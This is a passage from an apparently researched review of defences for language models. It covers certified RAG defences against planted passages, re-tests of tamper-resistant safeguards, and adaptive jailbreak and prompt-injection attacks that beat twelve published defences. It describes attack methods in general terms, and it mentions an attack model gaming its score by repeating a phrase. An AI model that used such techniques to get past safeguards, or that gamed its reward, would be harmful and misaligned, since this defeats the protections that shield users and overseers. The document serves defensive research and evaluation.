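- If |η − k′| < A − B ≤ η + k′, the attacker may be able to switch between the leading token and the no-passage token, but can't introduce another.
- If 0 < A − B ≤ η − k′, the defence always picks the no-passage token.
- Otherwise the attacker might introduce a token of their own, and the certified score is zero.

Each case of the second kind creates two branches, and τ is the score of the worst complete answer across all branches. When a biography had more than 1,000 possible answers, Xiang and colleagues scored a random 100, so its τ is an estimate that may be too high, not a guarantee.

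### Accuracy and computing cost

The table shows results for ten retrieved passages, one of them planted. Each pair gives performance without an attack, then the certified figure. RealtimeQA contains questions about current events, and Natural Questions contains general questions. The biography figures are scores out of 100 given by GPT-3.5, and the token method's scores use the setting chosen for robustness.

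| Task | Model | No defence, no attack | Keywords | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Mistral-7B | 69.0% | 71.0% / 38.0% | 62.0% / 37.0% |
| RealtimeQA | Llama-2-7B | 61.0% | 64.0% / 34.0% | 61.0% / 31.0% |
| RealtimeQA | GPT-3.5 | 65.4% | 56.4% / 37.8% | – |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 61.0% / 26.0% | 62.0% / 29.0% |
| Natural Questions | Llama-2-7B | 57.0% | 56.0% / 31.0% | 53.0% / 36.0% |
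| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 58.8% | 54.2% / 37.0% | – |
| Biographies | Mistral-7B | 78.4 | 64.8 / 46.6 | 63.4 / 51.2 |
| Biographies | Llama-2-7B | 71.8 | 62.2 / 46.4 | 62.4 / 41.6 |
| Biographies | GPT-3.5 | 76.6 | 59.4 / 24.0 | – |

On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, majority voting certified 69% to 71% of answers, with 76% to 81% correct without an attack. The tests used only 100 questions per data set and 50 biographies, because certification takes a lot of computation. The GPT-3.5 figures are not a strict guarantee, because the proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. GPT-3.5 did not, so Xiang and colleagues averaged five runs.

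The defence lowered the two open models' accuracy on short answers by at most seven percentage points. GPT-3.5 lost nine points on RealtimeQA, and biography scores fell more. A smaller η kept Llama's biography score within 1.2 points of the undefended score, but the certified score of 38.8 is an estimate.

The keyword threshold, α, also trades accuracy for robustness. In an earlier version of the paper, with α at 0.3, Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 59% and its certified accuracy was 45%, compared with 71% and 38% in the table.

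Under actual attacks, RobustRAG did much better than its certified figures. With keyword aggregation, Mistral answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly after a prompt injection, compared with 5% without a defence. The defence also reduced how often the attacker's answer appeared, from 66% to 15%.

RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an undefended system. Producing ten separate answers takes less than ten times as long because the model reads only one passage for each.

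### The patch defences in a new form

An image patch and a planted passage are both small parts of the input that the attacker controls completely. The defences against them are also very similar, and PatchGuard is the image defence closest to those for retrieved text.

| Part | Patch defences | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | One patch of limited size | Up to k′ of k passages |
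| What keeps the damage local | Small receptive fields in PatchGuard | A separate answer from each passage |
| What limits the damage | Masks over features or pixels | A keyword threshold, or capped probabilities |
| The bound | A wrong label's score can't exceed its total outside the attacker's window | A keyword's count can rise by at most k′ |
| What certification needs | The clean image and true label | The original passages and reference answer |

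RobustRAG's keyword filtering only loosely resembles PatchGuard's masking. PatchGuard removes the region with the strongest evidence for each label, whereas RobustRAG removes keywords with too little support. Retrieved passages are also already separate, while PatchGuard had to divide an image artificially, which lost it much of its accuracy. This may be one reason RobustRAG loses less accuracy on short answers.

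The earlier version of Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG paper cites certified defences against adversarial patches and says that they handle only classification, whereas RobustRAG also handles text generation. The later version cites PatchGuard among certified classifiers that can lose 10% to 20% of their accuracy on ImageNet. Both versions justify the proof on the grounds that adaptive attackers have broken earlier defences. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes the same pattern in retrieval defences, where a layered set of detectors failed only when the attacker adapted to it.

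### Rare facts, many planted passages and long answers

RobustRAG works best when many passages contain the answer. If only one does and the others lead to different answers, the right keyword falls below the threshold even without an attack. If the others lead to "I don't know", the threshold drops and a planted keyword can pass it. With α at 0.2, one planted passage can introduce a new keyword whenever four or fewer genuine passages produce an answer.

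Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, found that an average of 26% of the documents Google returned for RealtimeQA, and 31% for Natural Questions, contained the correct answer word for word. This shortage of documents containing the answer probably explains much of the gap between clean and certified accuracy. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that attacks weaken when the retriever finds more texts with the right answer.

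More planted passages also weaken the guarantee. Certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed above 50% when three of the ten passages were planted but fell to zero with five. An attacker who can rewrite existing passages is stronger than one who can only add new ones, because they can remove the best evidence. Against one rewritten passage, Mistral's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 38% to 28% with keywords and from 37% to 23% with tokens.

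*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports that poisoning attacks succeeded 73% to 80% of the time against RobustRAG. These results need not contradict RobustRAG's proof, which covers only a limited number of planted passages. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks such as *PoisonedRAG* work only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer.

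Long answers lose information when the defence reduces them to keywords. The defence also handles questions poorly when they require combining facts from several passages, because the model reads each passage alone. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. They also tested having the model read passages in groups of three, which removed Mistral's seven-point loss on RealtimeQA but lowered certified accuracy, since one bad passage then corrupts its whole group. Widening PatchGuard's receptive fields had a similar effect.

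For short answers, the certificate also doesn't guarantee that a reply is free of wrong answers. The scoring rule accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, so one naming both Everest and Fuji would count as correct.

### ReliabilityRAG: removing documents that disagree

ReliabilityRAG, which Xiang and Mittal also co-wrote, filters the documents and then lets the model read the remaining ones together. In this respect it is closer to PatchCleanser, which hides part of an image and gives the rest to an ordinary classifier.

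The model again answers from each document separately. A second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The defence then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked documents, on the assumption that attackers will find it hard to get a document to the top of search results.

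Shen and colleagues give the example of a search for the best-selling phone in the United States in 2023. Three documents lead to the answer "iPhone 14" or "iPhone", and two planted ones lead to "fakePhone". The first three form the largest consistent set, so the model receives only those.

If the checker never makes a mistake and the genuine documents all agree, this method removes every planted document as long as fewer than half are planted. Shen and colleagues also prove a result for an imperfect checker when at most a fifth of the documents are planted. The chance of keeping a planted document then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. But the theorem requires

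ε₁ < μ / m, with μ < ½

where ε₁ is how often the checker finds a false contradiction between two genuine documents, m is the number of genuine documents and μ is now a constant. With 8 genuine documents the error rate must be below 6.25%, and with 40 it must be below 1.25%. So more documents help only if the checker is accurate enough.

The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent, but wording that gets past the checker for one correct answer will probably get past it for other answers that say the same thing. The guarantee is therefore weaker than RobustRAG's, which doesn't depend on a second model judging the attacker's text.

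In tests, ReliabilityRAG was usually more accurate than RobustRAG. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results with ten documents, before and after a prompt injection in the first or last one, using the keyword version of RobustRAG.

| Task | Defence | No attack | First document | Last document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | None | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
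| Biographies | None | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The clearest gain is on biographies, because the model can write from whole documents instead of keywords. The comparison on short answers may be somewhat unfair to RobustRAG, which scored 56% on RealtimeQA with Mistral and no attack. That is close to the 59% from the earlier, stricter threshold and far below the later 71%, though the two studies judged answers differently.

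Checking every set of documents becomes too slow for long lists. For 50 documents, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs, favouring high-ranked documents, and compare the resulting answers. If planted documents have 10% of the total weight, the probability that a pair contains none of them is 0.9², or 81%, and the probability that at least half the pairs contain none is at least 97.9%.

The top document has about 10% of the weight under the settings used, yet a prompt injection there succeeded about 22% of the time with Mistral on RealtimeQA, compared with 1% at the bottom of the list. Clean pairs help only if they contain an answer, and many did not. With a poisoned top document, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA was 59.6% under ReliabilityRAG and 62.6% under RobustRAG.

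Shen and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. The checker rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting "A", so they planted a document instructing the model to give both the right and the wrong answer. When placed in the top position, this document reached the final set for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4% for the ordinary attack. But accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose the right answer when it also read genuine documents. Shen and colleagues tested only this strategy, on one model and one data set, and called for a wider range of adaptive attacks.

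With Mistral, filtering ten documents raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. The method may also discard a legitimate minority view when reliable sources disagree.

### Guarantees at other stages

Xiang and colleagues had suggested protecting the retriever as well, so that fewer planted passages reach the model. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes two defences for the retriever and gives a sufficient condition for one of them to be robust. *RAGSentinel* (2026) instead uses vectors that represent the meaning of the retrieved texts to find a consensus among them.

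Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, also use such vectors, partly to avoid RobustRAG's repeated runs of the language model. They form small subsets of the retrieved texts, represent each subset as a vector, and find the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors. The subset at the ball's centre supplies the information for the answer. The method requires most subsets to be free of planted text. Ten texts form 45 possible pairs, of which a majority, 28, are clean if two texts are planted, but only 21 are clean if three are.

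Tan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 71% on MS MARCO, a collection of search questions, when 20% of the retrieved texts were poisoned. They designed the method mainly to defend against false statements, not prompt injection. Their theorem limits how far an attacker can move the selected vector, but it does not guarantee the answer, because two sentences that differ only in the name of a mountain can have very similar vectors.

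## Informed attackers against language model defences, 2024 to 2026

RobustRAG has a proof, but most language model defences do not, so their designers have to rely on tests. Although adaptive evaluation was normal for image defences by 2020, designers of language model defences often went back to fixed lists of known attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence.

Two studies re-tested such defences with better attacks. Princeton researchers led the first, and Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, then at Google, were among their co-authors. Nasr, Carlini and several others later led the second. One of them was Chawin Sitawarin, first author of Princeton's traffic-sign study, who was by then at Google DeepMind.

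### Two defences meant to survive fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive fine-tuning by anyone who downloads a model's weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested two of these safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They chose these two because the designers had stated clearly which attacks the defences should withstand.

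RepNoise, by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, is meant to remove the information a model needs to answer harmful questions. It trains the model to lower

( loss on ordinary text ) − α · ( loss on harmful answers ) + β · ( distance from noise )

The last term measures how far the model's internal representations of harmful text are from random noise, and α and β set the balance between the terms. Rosati's team reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

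Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for "tampering attack resistance". Its main version is meant to remove expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. TAR first pushes the model's representations of such text towards random vectors. It then applies the idea of adversarial training to a model's weights instead of an image's pixels:

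min over θ of λ₁ · average over attacks of [ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ · L_retain( θ )

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is those weights after a simulated 64-step fine-tuning attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model's predictions on the dangerous text are still very uncertain, and L_retain is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. Computing gradients through a whole fine-tuning run may not be feasible, so TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

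The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. It reported tests against 28 "adversaries", most of them the same kind of attack with different training settings. Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%.

### What changed when Princeton repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues used the defence designers' released models and code, and tested only fine-tuning attacks. They first changed only the order of the training examples, which depends on a random seed. RepNoise's code had shuffling switched off. TAR's code was supposed to shuffle the examples, but a library function could cancel the shuffling. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times.

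The new results included some similar to those originally reported, but also much worse ones. At two of the three learning rates (the size of each update), the most successful attack made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the same model without a defence. TAR's designers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of every attack reached more than 60%, compared with about 71% for the undefended model.

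An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so a defence that usually holds may offer little protection. If an attack works one time in five and the runs are independent, it has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten runs.

Other evaluation choices also affected the results:

- **Training software.** Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used training library in place of the designers' own code. The attacks became more consistent and generally more successful. RepNoise's original code had also computed the loss on the questions and on meaningless filler tokens, instead of only on the answers.
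- **Training settings.** One of the original attacks on TAR sometimes failed. With a different schedule for the size of the updates, it recovered most of the knowledge in every run and needed no more computing.
- **Question format.** An early TAR model scored at chance on the biology questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%, before any fine-tuning.
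- **Data.** About 75% of RepNoise's test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. The main re-test kept this overlap so that the results would be comparable.
- **Averaging.** TAR's designers had themselves found that LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, largely broke the defence. But LoRA accounted for only two of the 28 adversaries, so it hardly affected the average.

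The training schedule mattered because TAR produced enormous gradients during the first few steps of the failed attacks, and the resulting updates probably damaged the model. Schedules that began with smaller updates avoided this. TAR therefore seems to have had a weakness like the obfuscated gradients that made some image defences look strong in 2018.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether RepNoise and TAR had removed the dangerous information, and found that both had only hidden it. Training on unrelated material shouldn't bring back information that has been removed, but 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions, and the TAR model's knowledge largely returned after training on text that the defence was designed to leave alone.

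TAR also had side effects. Its designers had found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities included biology texts by mistake, and they released a second version of the model trained without them. This version no longer gave better answers in the chat format, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its accuracy on school mathematics was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and its accuracy on programming problems fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with 18.8% of the 330 harmful requests the group had collected in 2023, up from 4.3%.

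The re-test covered only two defences, and only the biology version of TAR, so it can't show that durable safeguards are impossible. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may still make attacks harder. They compare a well-defined claim about a defence to a safe's rating, which might certify that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### How the designers responded

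The designers of both defences discussed the re-test with the Princeton researchers and commented on a draft. Tamirisa and colleagues then revised their paper. It now claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" instead of thousands, and reports averages over repeated runs with different seeds. Across 26 adversaries, average accuracy on the biology questions after an attack was 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that protection varies under LoRA-style attacks and at some learning rates, and that TAR lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average. They maintain that the results show progress is possible.

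The revised claim is easier to defend, and the repeated runs address one of the main criticisms. But the headline figure is still an average over adversaries, whereas an attacker would choose the most effective one.

Rosati's team had themselves acknowledged the problem with seeds in an appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024), which describes RepNoise as very sensitive to training settings. It withstood three passes through the harmful data with one seed, but failed within a single pass with another seed at the same learning rate. The main results all used one standard seed.

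Single-seed results were still a problem in November 2026. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defence, BECON. With the first seed, RepNoise had the lower harmfulness score after a long attack, 15.7 against BECON's 27.5. With two other seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed near 25. The main tables had used the first seed alone, the only one of the three in which RepNoise did better.

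### Twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections

The second study examined attacks on what a model reads. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences fell into four groups:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks off the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers.
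- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to block suspicious text.
- **Secrets.** Data Sentinel checks whether a piece of text stops a model from repeating a hidden key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task. If it takes the same actions as before, the instructions probably came from the text it read and not from the user.

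Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, each of which involves trying an input, scoring the result and using the score to improve the next attempt. Gradient attacks use the model's gradients to choose which tokens to change, much as Zou and colleagues' suffix attack did. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model generates inputs and is trained on its successes. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. In the fourth family, people write the inputs. The researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

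In their original evaluations, most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero, but most now failed more than 90% of the time. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, on 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every test against StruQ, which Sitawarin had helped to design. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on a standard set of attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. In its original evaluation, Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks, but the new ones evaded it every time.

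The remaining defences protect agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with planted instructions. The table compares AgentDojo's standard attack with the search attack, which had up to 800 attempts per scenario. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

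| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, standard attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
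| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The first row shows why the standard attack is a poor test. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have got a perfect score. The search attack succeeded in three quarters of the same scenarios.

Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor each cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini by about 20 to 30 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would overcome this, but they did not test it. PIGuard was also the most resistant with Gemini, though the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

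The results for MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% when the language model writing the attacks had information on how MELON worked.

The study left out one promising group of defences, which make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Planted instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so attacks on most of the chosen scenarios would have been certain to fail. Like RobustRAG, these defences rely on the structure of the system rather than the model's ability to recognise an attack. But they suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read untrusted text before it can decide what to do.

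### People against automated attacks

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking agents in AgentDojo. Participants could watch each agent's reasoning and actions and revise their attempts, but did not know whether a defence was in place. According to Nasr and colleagues, they beat every challenge, finding 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

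At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because dozens or hundreds of them might try a scenario that the search attempted once. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The competition's figures for individual defences are harder to interpret. The share of submissions that fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with MELON, but the share that fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the increase with PromptGuard probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried, which makes the decrease with MELON less convincing too.

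### Why language models are harder to test than classifiers

Earlier in 2025, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had helped to set the standards for testing image defences, co-wrote a paper explaining some of these difficulties. The paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), argues that problems in this field have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

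Researchers have not agreed on a limit for what an attacker can do to a language model. For image classifiers, they used a perturbation budget, which caps how much an attacker can change an image, and this let them compare defences. The cap made sense because a big enough change to an image also changes its correct label. A language model should never explain how to build a bomb, however the request is worded, so any text can count as a jailbreak. Attackers may also change the model's weights. Studying this would be pointless for a classifier, since anyone can ruin one by retraining it, but someone who wants dangerous instructions from a language model doesn't mind if it gets worse at other things.

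Success is also hard to define. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but people can disagree about whether a language model's answer is harmful, and an answer that seems harmful may be useless to a criminal. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Others can be fooled, and a defence that filters answers in the same way as the judge may get a nearly perfect score without being safe. Nasr and colleagues had a related problem with their reinforcement learning attack on StruQ, which learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times without achieving anything meaningful.

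Automatic attacks are also weaker on text than on images, because an attacker can't adjust tokens in small steps as with pixels. Nasr and colleagues point out that the suffix attack of 2023 tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidates, to find one 20-token suffix. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Fine-tuning attacks have smooth gradients, but they adjust far more numbers than image attacks do and have many more settings that an attacker can get wrong, as the re-test of TAR showed.

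Finally, companies often update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues also consider three arguments against their view: the field may look less successful because it has moved from artificial problems to real ones, preventing one kind of output might be easier than labelling every image correctly, and newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that typical attacks may now fail more often, but see little improvement against the best attacks. An attacker can also split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, which makes it hard to verify that a model will never reveal a given piece of information. They recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness study narrower, exactly defined problems, as image researchers did with small perturbation budgets.

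Their point about weak automatic attacks has become less true. The search attack beat most of the agent defences in 2025. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, announced an automated method that produces jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

### When a defence that can be beaten is still useful

A defence that fails against a determined expert may still stop most people. Nasr and colleagues describe filters as useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a larger system. A company that hosts its own model can also watch for repeated attempts and close the account. How much this monitoring helps depends on how many attempts an attacker needs. Successful search attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro typically took 13 attempts without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. Those on GPT-5 Mini defended by MELON typically took 110.

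Tests of commercial models give better evidence that safeguards can make attacks harder. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's testers had broken every leading model they tried, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which reliably get accurate harmful information out of a model over many exchanges, a stricter standard than getting a single offensive reply.

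Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for some other kinds of harm. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to the work companies put into safeguards. Seven hours of expert time would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others may be able to reuse it.

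Rando and colleagues warn that outsiders can't properly examine layered and secret defences. A company may then mistake the difficulty of testing its system for security.

### Safeguard testing in 2026

Much of the outside testing of leading commercial models now happens through voluntary agreements. The UK AI Security Institute works with OpenAI and Anthropic before and after models are released, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests. UK government officials said in the report's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that safeguards were improving but that testers had found some way around those of every system. Joint tests of biological safeguards with the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. A separate exercise on agents, with the security company Gray Swan,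 identified 62,000 vulnerabilities.

Developers of open models have published less about such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports no indication in public documents that the leading developers were rigorously testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed. Davies found open models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, and nobody can monitor a model that runs on an attacker's own computer.

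Defences for open models have also kept failing against attacks their designers did not consider. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that, against defences built to survive fine-tuning, two simple attacks that involve no training raised the success rate from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. One starts the model's reply for it, exploiting a weakness that members of the Princeton group had studied in 2024. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the same conference, likewise argues that testing only against fine-tuning is incomplete, because users can manipulate a model's prompts or internal representations with much less effort.

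Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start, so there is less knowledge to hide. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this makes a model more resistant to tampering. Its tests included 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that this much fine-tuning would cost an attacker about $200. The models were small, and the post notes that nobody had yet rigorously studied how the cost of an attack changes as models grow.

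## Evidence that the earlier work influenced the later

Author lists, citations and the researchers' own statements are better evidence of a connection than similarities in the work. The group's work on language models often resembles its work on images, but it also resembles what the rest of the field was doing.

### Who wrote the papers

The table covers five papers that members of the group wrote about language models trained to refuse harmful requests. It separates the authors who had also written the group's 2022 backdoor papers from the others.

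| Paper | Also wrote the backdoor papers | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Image jailbreak, June 2023 | Qi, Mittal | Kaixuan Huang, Panda, Henderson, Mengdi Wang |
| Fine-tuning attacks, October 2023 | Qi, Xie, Mittal | Zeng, Chen, Jia, Henderson |
| Safety-critical weights, February 2024 | Qi, Xie, Mittal | Boyi Wei, Kaixuan Huang, Yangsibo Huang, Xia, Mengdi Wang, Henderson |
| Alignment in the first tokens, June 2024 | Qi, Mittal | Panda, Lyu, Ma, Roy, Beirami, Henderson |
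| Re-test of durable safeguards, December 2024 | Qi, Xie, Mittal | Boyi Wei, Carlini, Yangsibo Huang, He, Jagielski, Nasr, Henderson |

Qi and Mittal are on all five papers, but so is Peter Henderson, who did not work on the backdoor papers. Henderson was at Stanford when the first two of the five came out and had moved to Princeton by 2024. He and Mittal jointly supervised Qi's doctorate. Qi, Xie and Mittal account for 13 of the 40 author credits, and Qi is first or joint first author of four papers. The personal link between the two periods therefore depends heavily on Qi and Mittal. Bhagoji, Sehwag, Song and Mahloujifar, who did much of the group's work on images and privacy, are not on any of the five papers.

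The patch researchers had a smaller part in the first jailbreak paper. Qi and colleagues thank Tong Wu and Chong Xiang for "generous help and insightful discussions" but don't say what they discussed. Xiang and Mittal later wrote RobustRAG, the provable defence for models that read retrieved text, so the patch work is directly linked to that defence.

Funding also carried over at first. In both 2023 papers, Mittal acknowledges the same two National Science Foundation grants, which date from about 2015 and 2017, judging by their numbers. By the time of the 2024 paper on first tokens, Qi and Panda had a grant from OpenAI's Superalignment programme, and Qi and colleagues used computers provided by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

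Some former members have continued to work on language models. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Qi as a researcher at OpenAI who works on making language models robust. Sitawarin, later at Google DeepMind, kept working with the group after he left Princeton, and co-wrote *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang et al., 2023), a survey of patch defences, with Xiang, Wu and Mittal. These careers suggest that experience with image attacks was useful to companies building language models, but they don't show that any particular image paper influenced a later one.

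### What the language model papers cite

Two of the image jailbreak paper's 84 references are to the group's earlier work on images: the RobustBench leaderboard and the PatchCleanser defence. Qi and colleagues cite both among the defences they judged unsuitable for language models.

For the attack, they cite Mądry's gradient method and research on prompt tuning. When they write that adversarial examples are hard to defend against, they cite Carlini and Wagner, Athalye and colleagues, and Tramèr. They also point out that cameras and microphones give attackers a physical way into a model. The group's printed traffic signs would have been an obvious example, but they don't cite the traffic-sign papers.

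The fine-tuning paper cites the group's image work only once, in passing, when its appendix on hidden triggers cites the 2022 study of latent separability. The citation supports a point about spare capacity in neural networks, which is not that study's main subject, so Qi and colleagues may have meant to cite a different paper. Qi and Xie published another backdoor attack in 2022, without Mittal, that fits the point better. Qi writes on his website that it plants a backdoor by replacing a narrow slice of a finished network.

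The same paragraph of the appendix cites two backdoor papers by Yi Zeng, Ruoxi Jia and their colleagues. Zeng and Jia, of Virginia Tech, also co-wrote the fine-tuning paper. The hidden-trigger test could just as easily have come from them, even though it looks like a direct reuse of Princeton's backdoor research.

The paper on first tokens has 62 references and cites none of the group's work from before 2023. It does cite the image jailbreak, the fine-tuning paper and its set of test requests, and the study of safety-critical weights. Qi and colleagues draw related ideas from research on what alignment training changes in a model. They also connect their recovery training to control theory, where engineers design machines that can return to a safe state after something goes wrong.

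RobustRAG is different, because its authors do cite the certified patch defences as forerunners of their method.

Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. Researchers cite what readers need to follow and judge a paper, and seldom record where they learned a skill. Qi could have learned a great deal from two years of attacking image classifiers without having reason to cite the resulting papers. Still, if the authors had thought of the fine-tuning work as an extension of the group's backdoor research, they would probably have cited more than one of its papers, and in the main text.

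### What the researchers said

As a third-year doctoral student, in about 2023 or 2024, Qi wrote on his website that his research had covered adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors, and that recent work had "also expanded" into AI alignment. He listed the image jailbreak under both adversarial examples and alignment, so he evidently saw it as part of both. He listed another recent paper, probably the one on fine-tuning, under alignment but not under poisoning and backdoors.

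He attributes the change to the arrival of large general-purpose models and the industry's push towards artificial general intelligence. He mentions no result from the group.

His background also makes it less certain that the group taught him to think like an attacker. Before Princeton he studied at Zhejiang University, and he interned in the laboratory of Bo Li, who studies the security of machine learning. Xiang had also interned with Li, at the University of Illinois in 2018. Both may have arrived at Princeton with some of the habits seen in their later work.

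Xiang's statement is the most specific. In March 2024, about two months before RobustRAG appeared, he gave an online talk for ACTION (2024), a research institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In the abstract, he complains that adaptive attacks keep breaking defences and presents the three patch defences as a way to obtain proofs instead. He treats the patch as one case of a "local corruption attack", a term that could also cover a planted passage, and says he will discuss extending the algorithms to other "tasks, modalities, models, and attacks". He does not mention language models, but RobustRAG is an extension of this kind.

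Mittal's podcast interview took place before the group worked on jailbreaks, so it can't show how he saw the connection. Neither he nor Sehwag, who spoke on the same programme, discussed chatbots. Mittal told Nathans that his team "as well as the broader research community" had demonstrated the weaknesses of machine learning, and Sehwag talked about why models need to recognise inputs unlike their training data.

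### Whether the whole field turned at once

The main rival explanation is that everyone who studied attacks on image classifiers moved to language models at about the same time. If so, the same methods would have reached jailbreak research without the Princeton group's earlier work.

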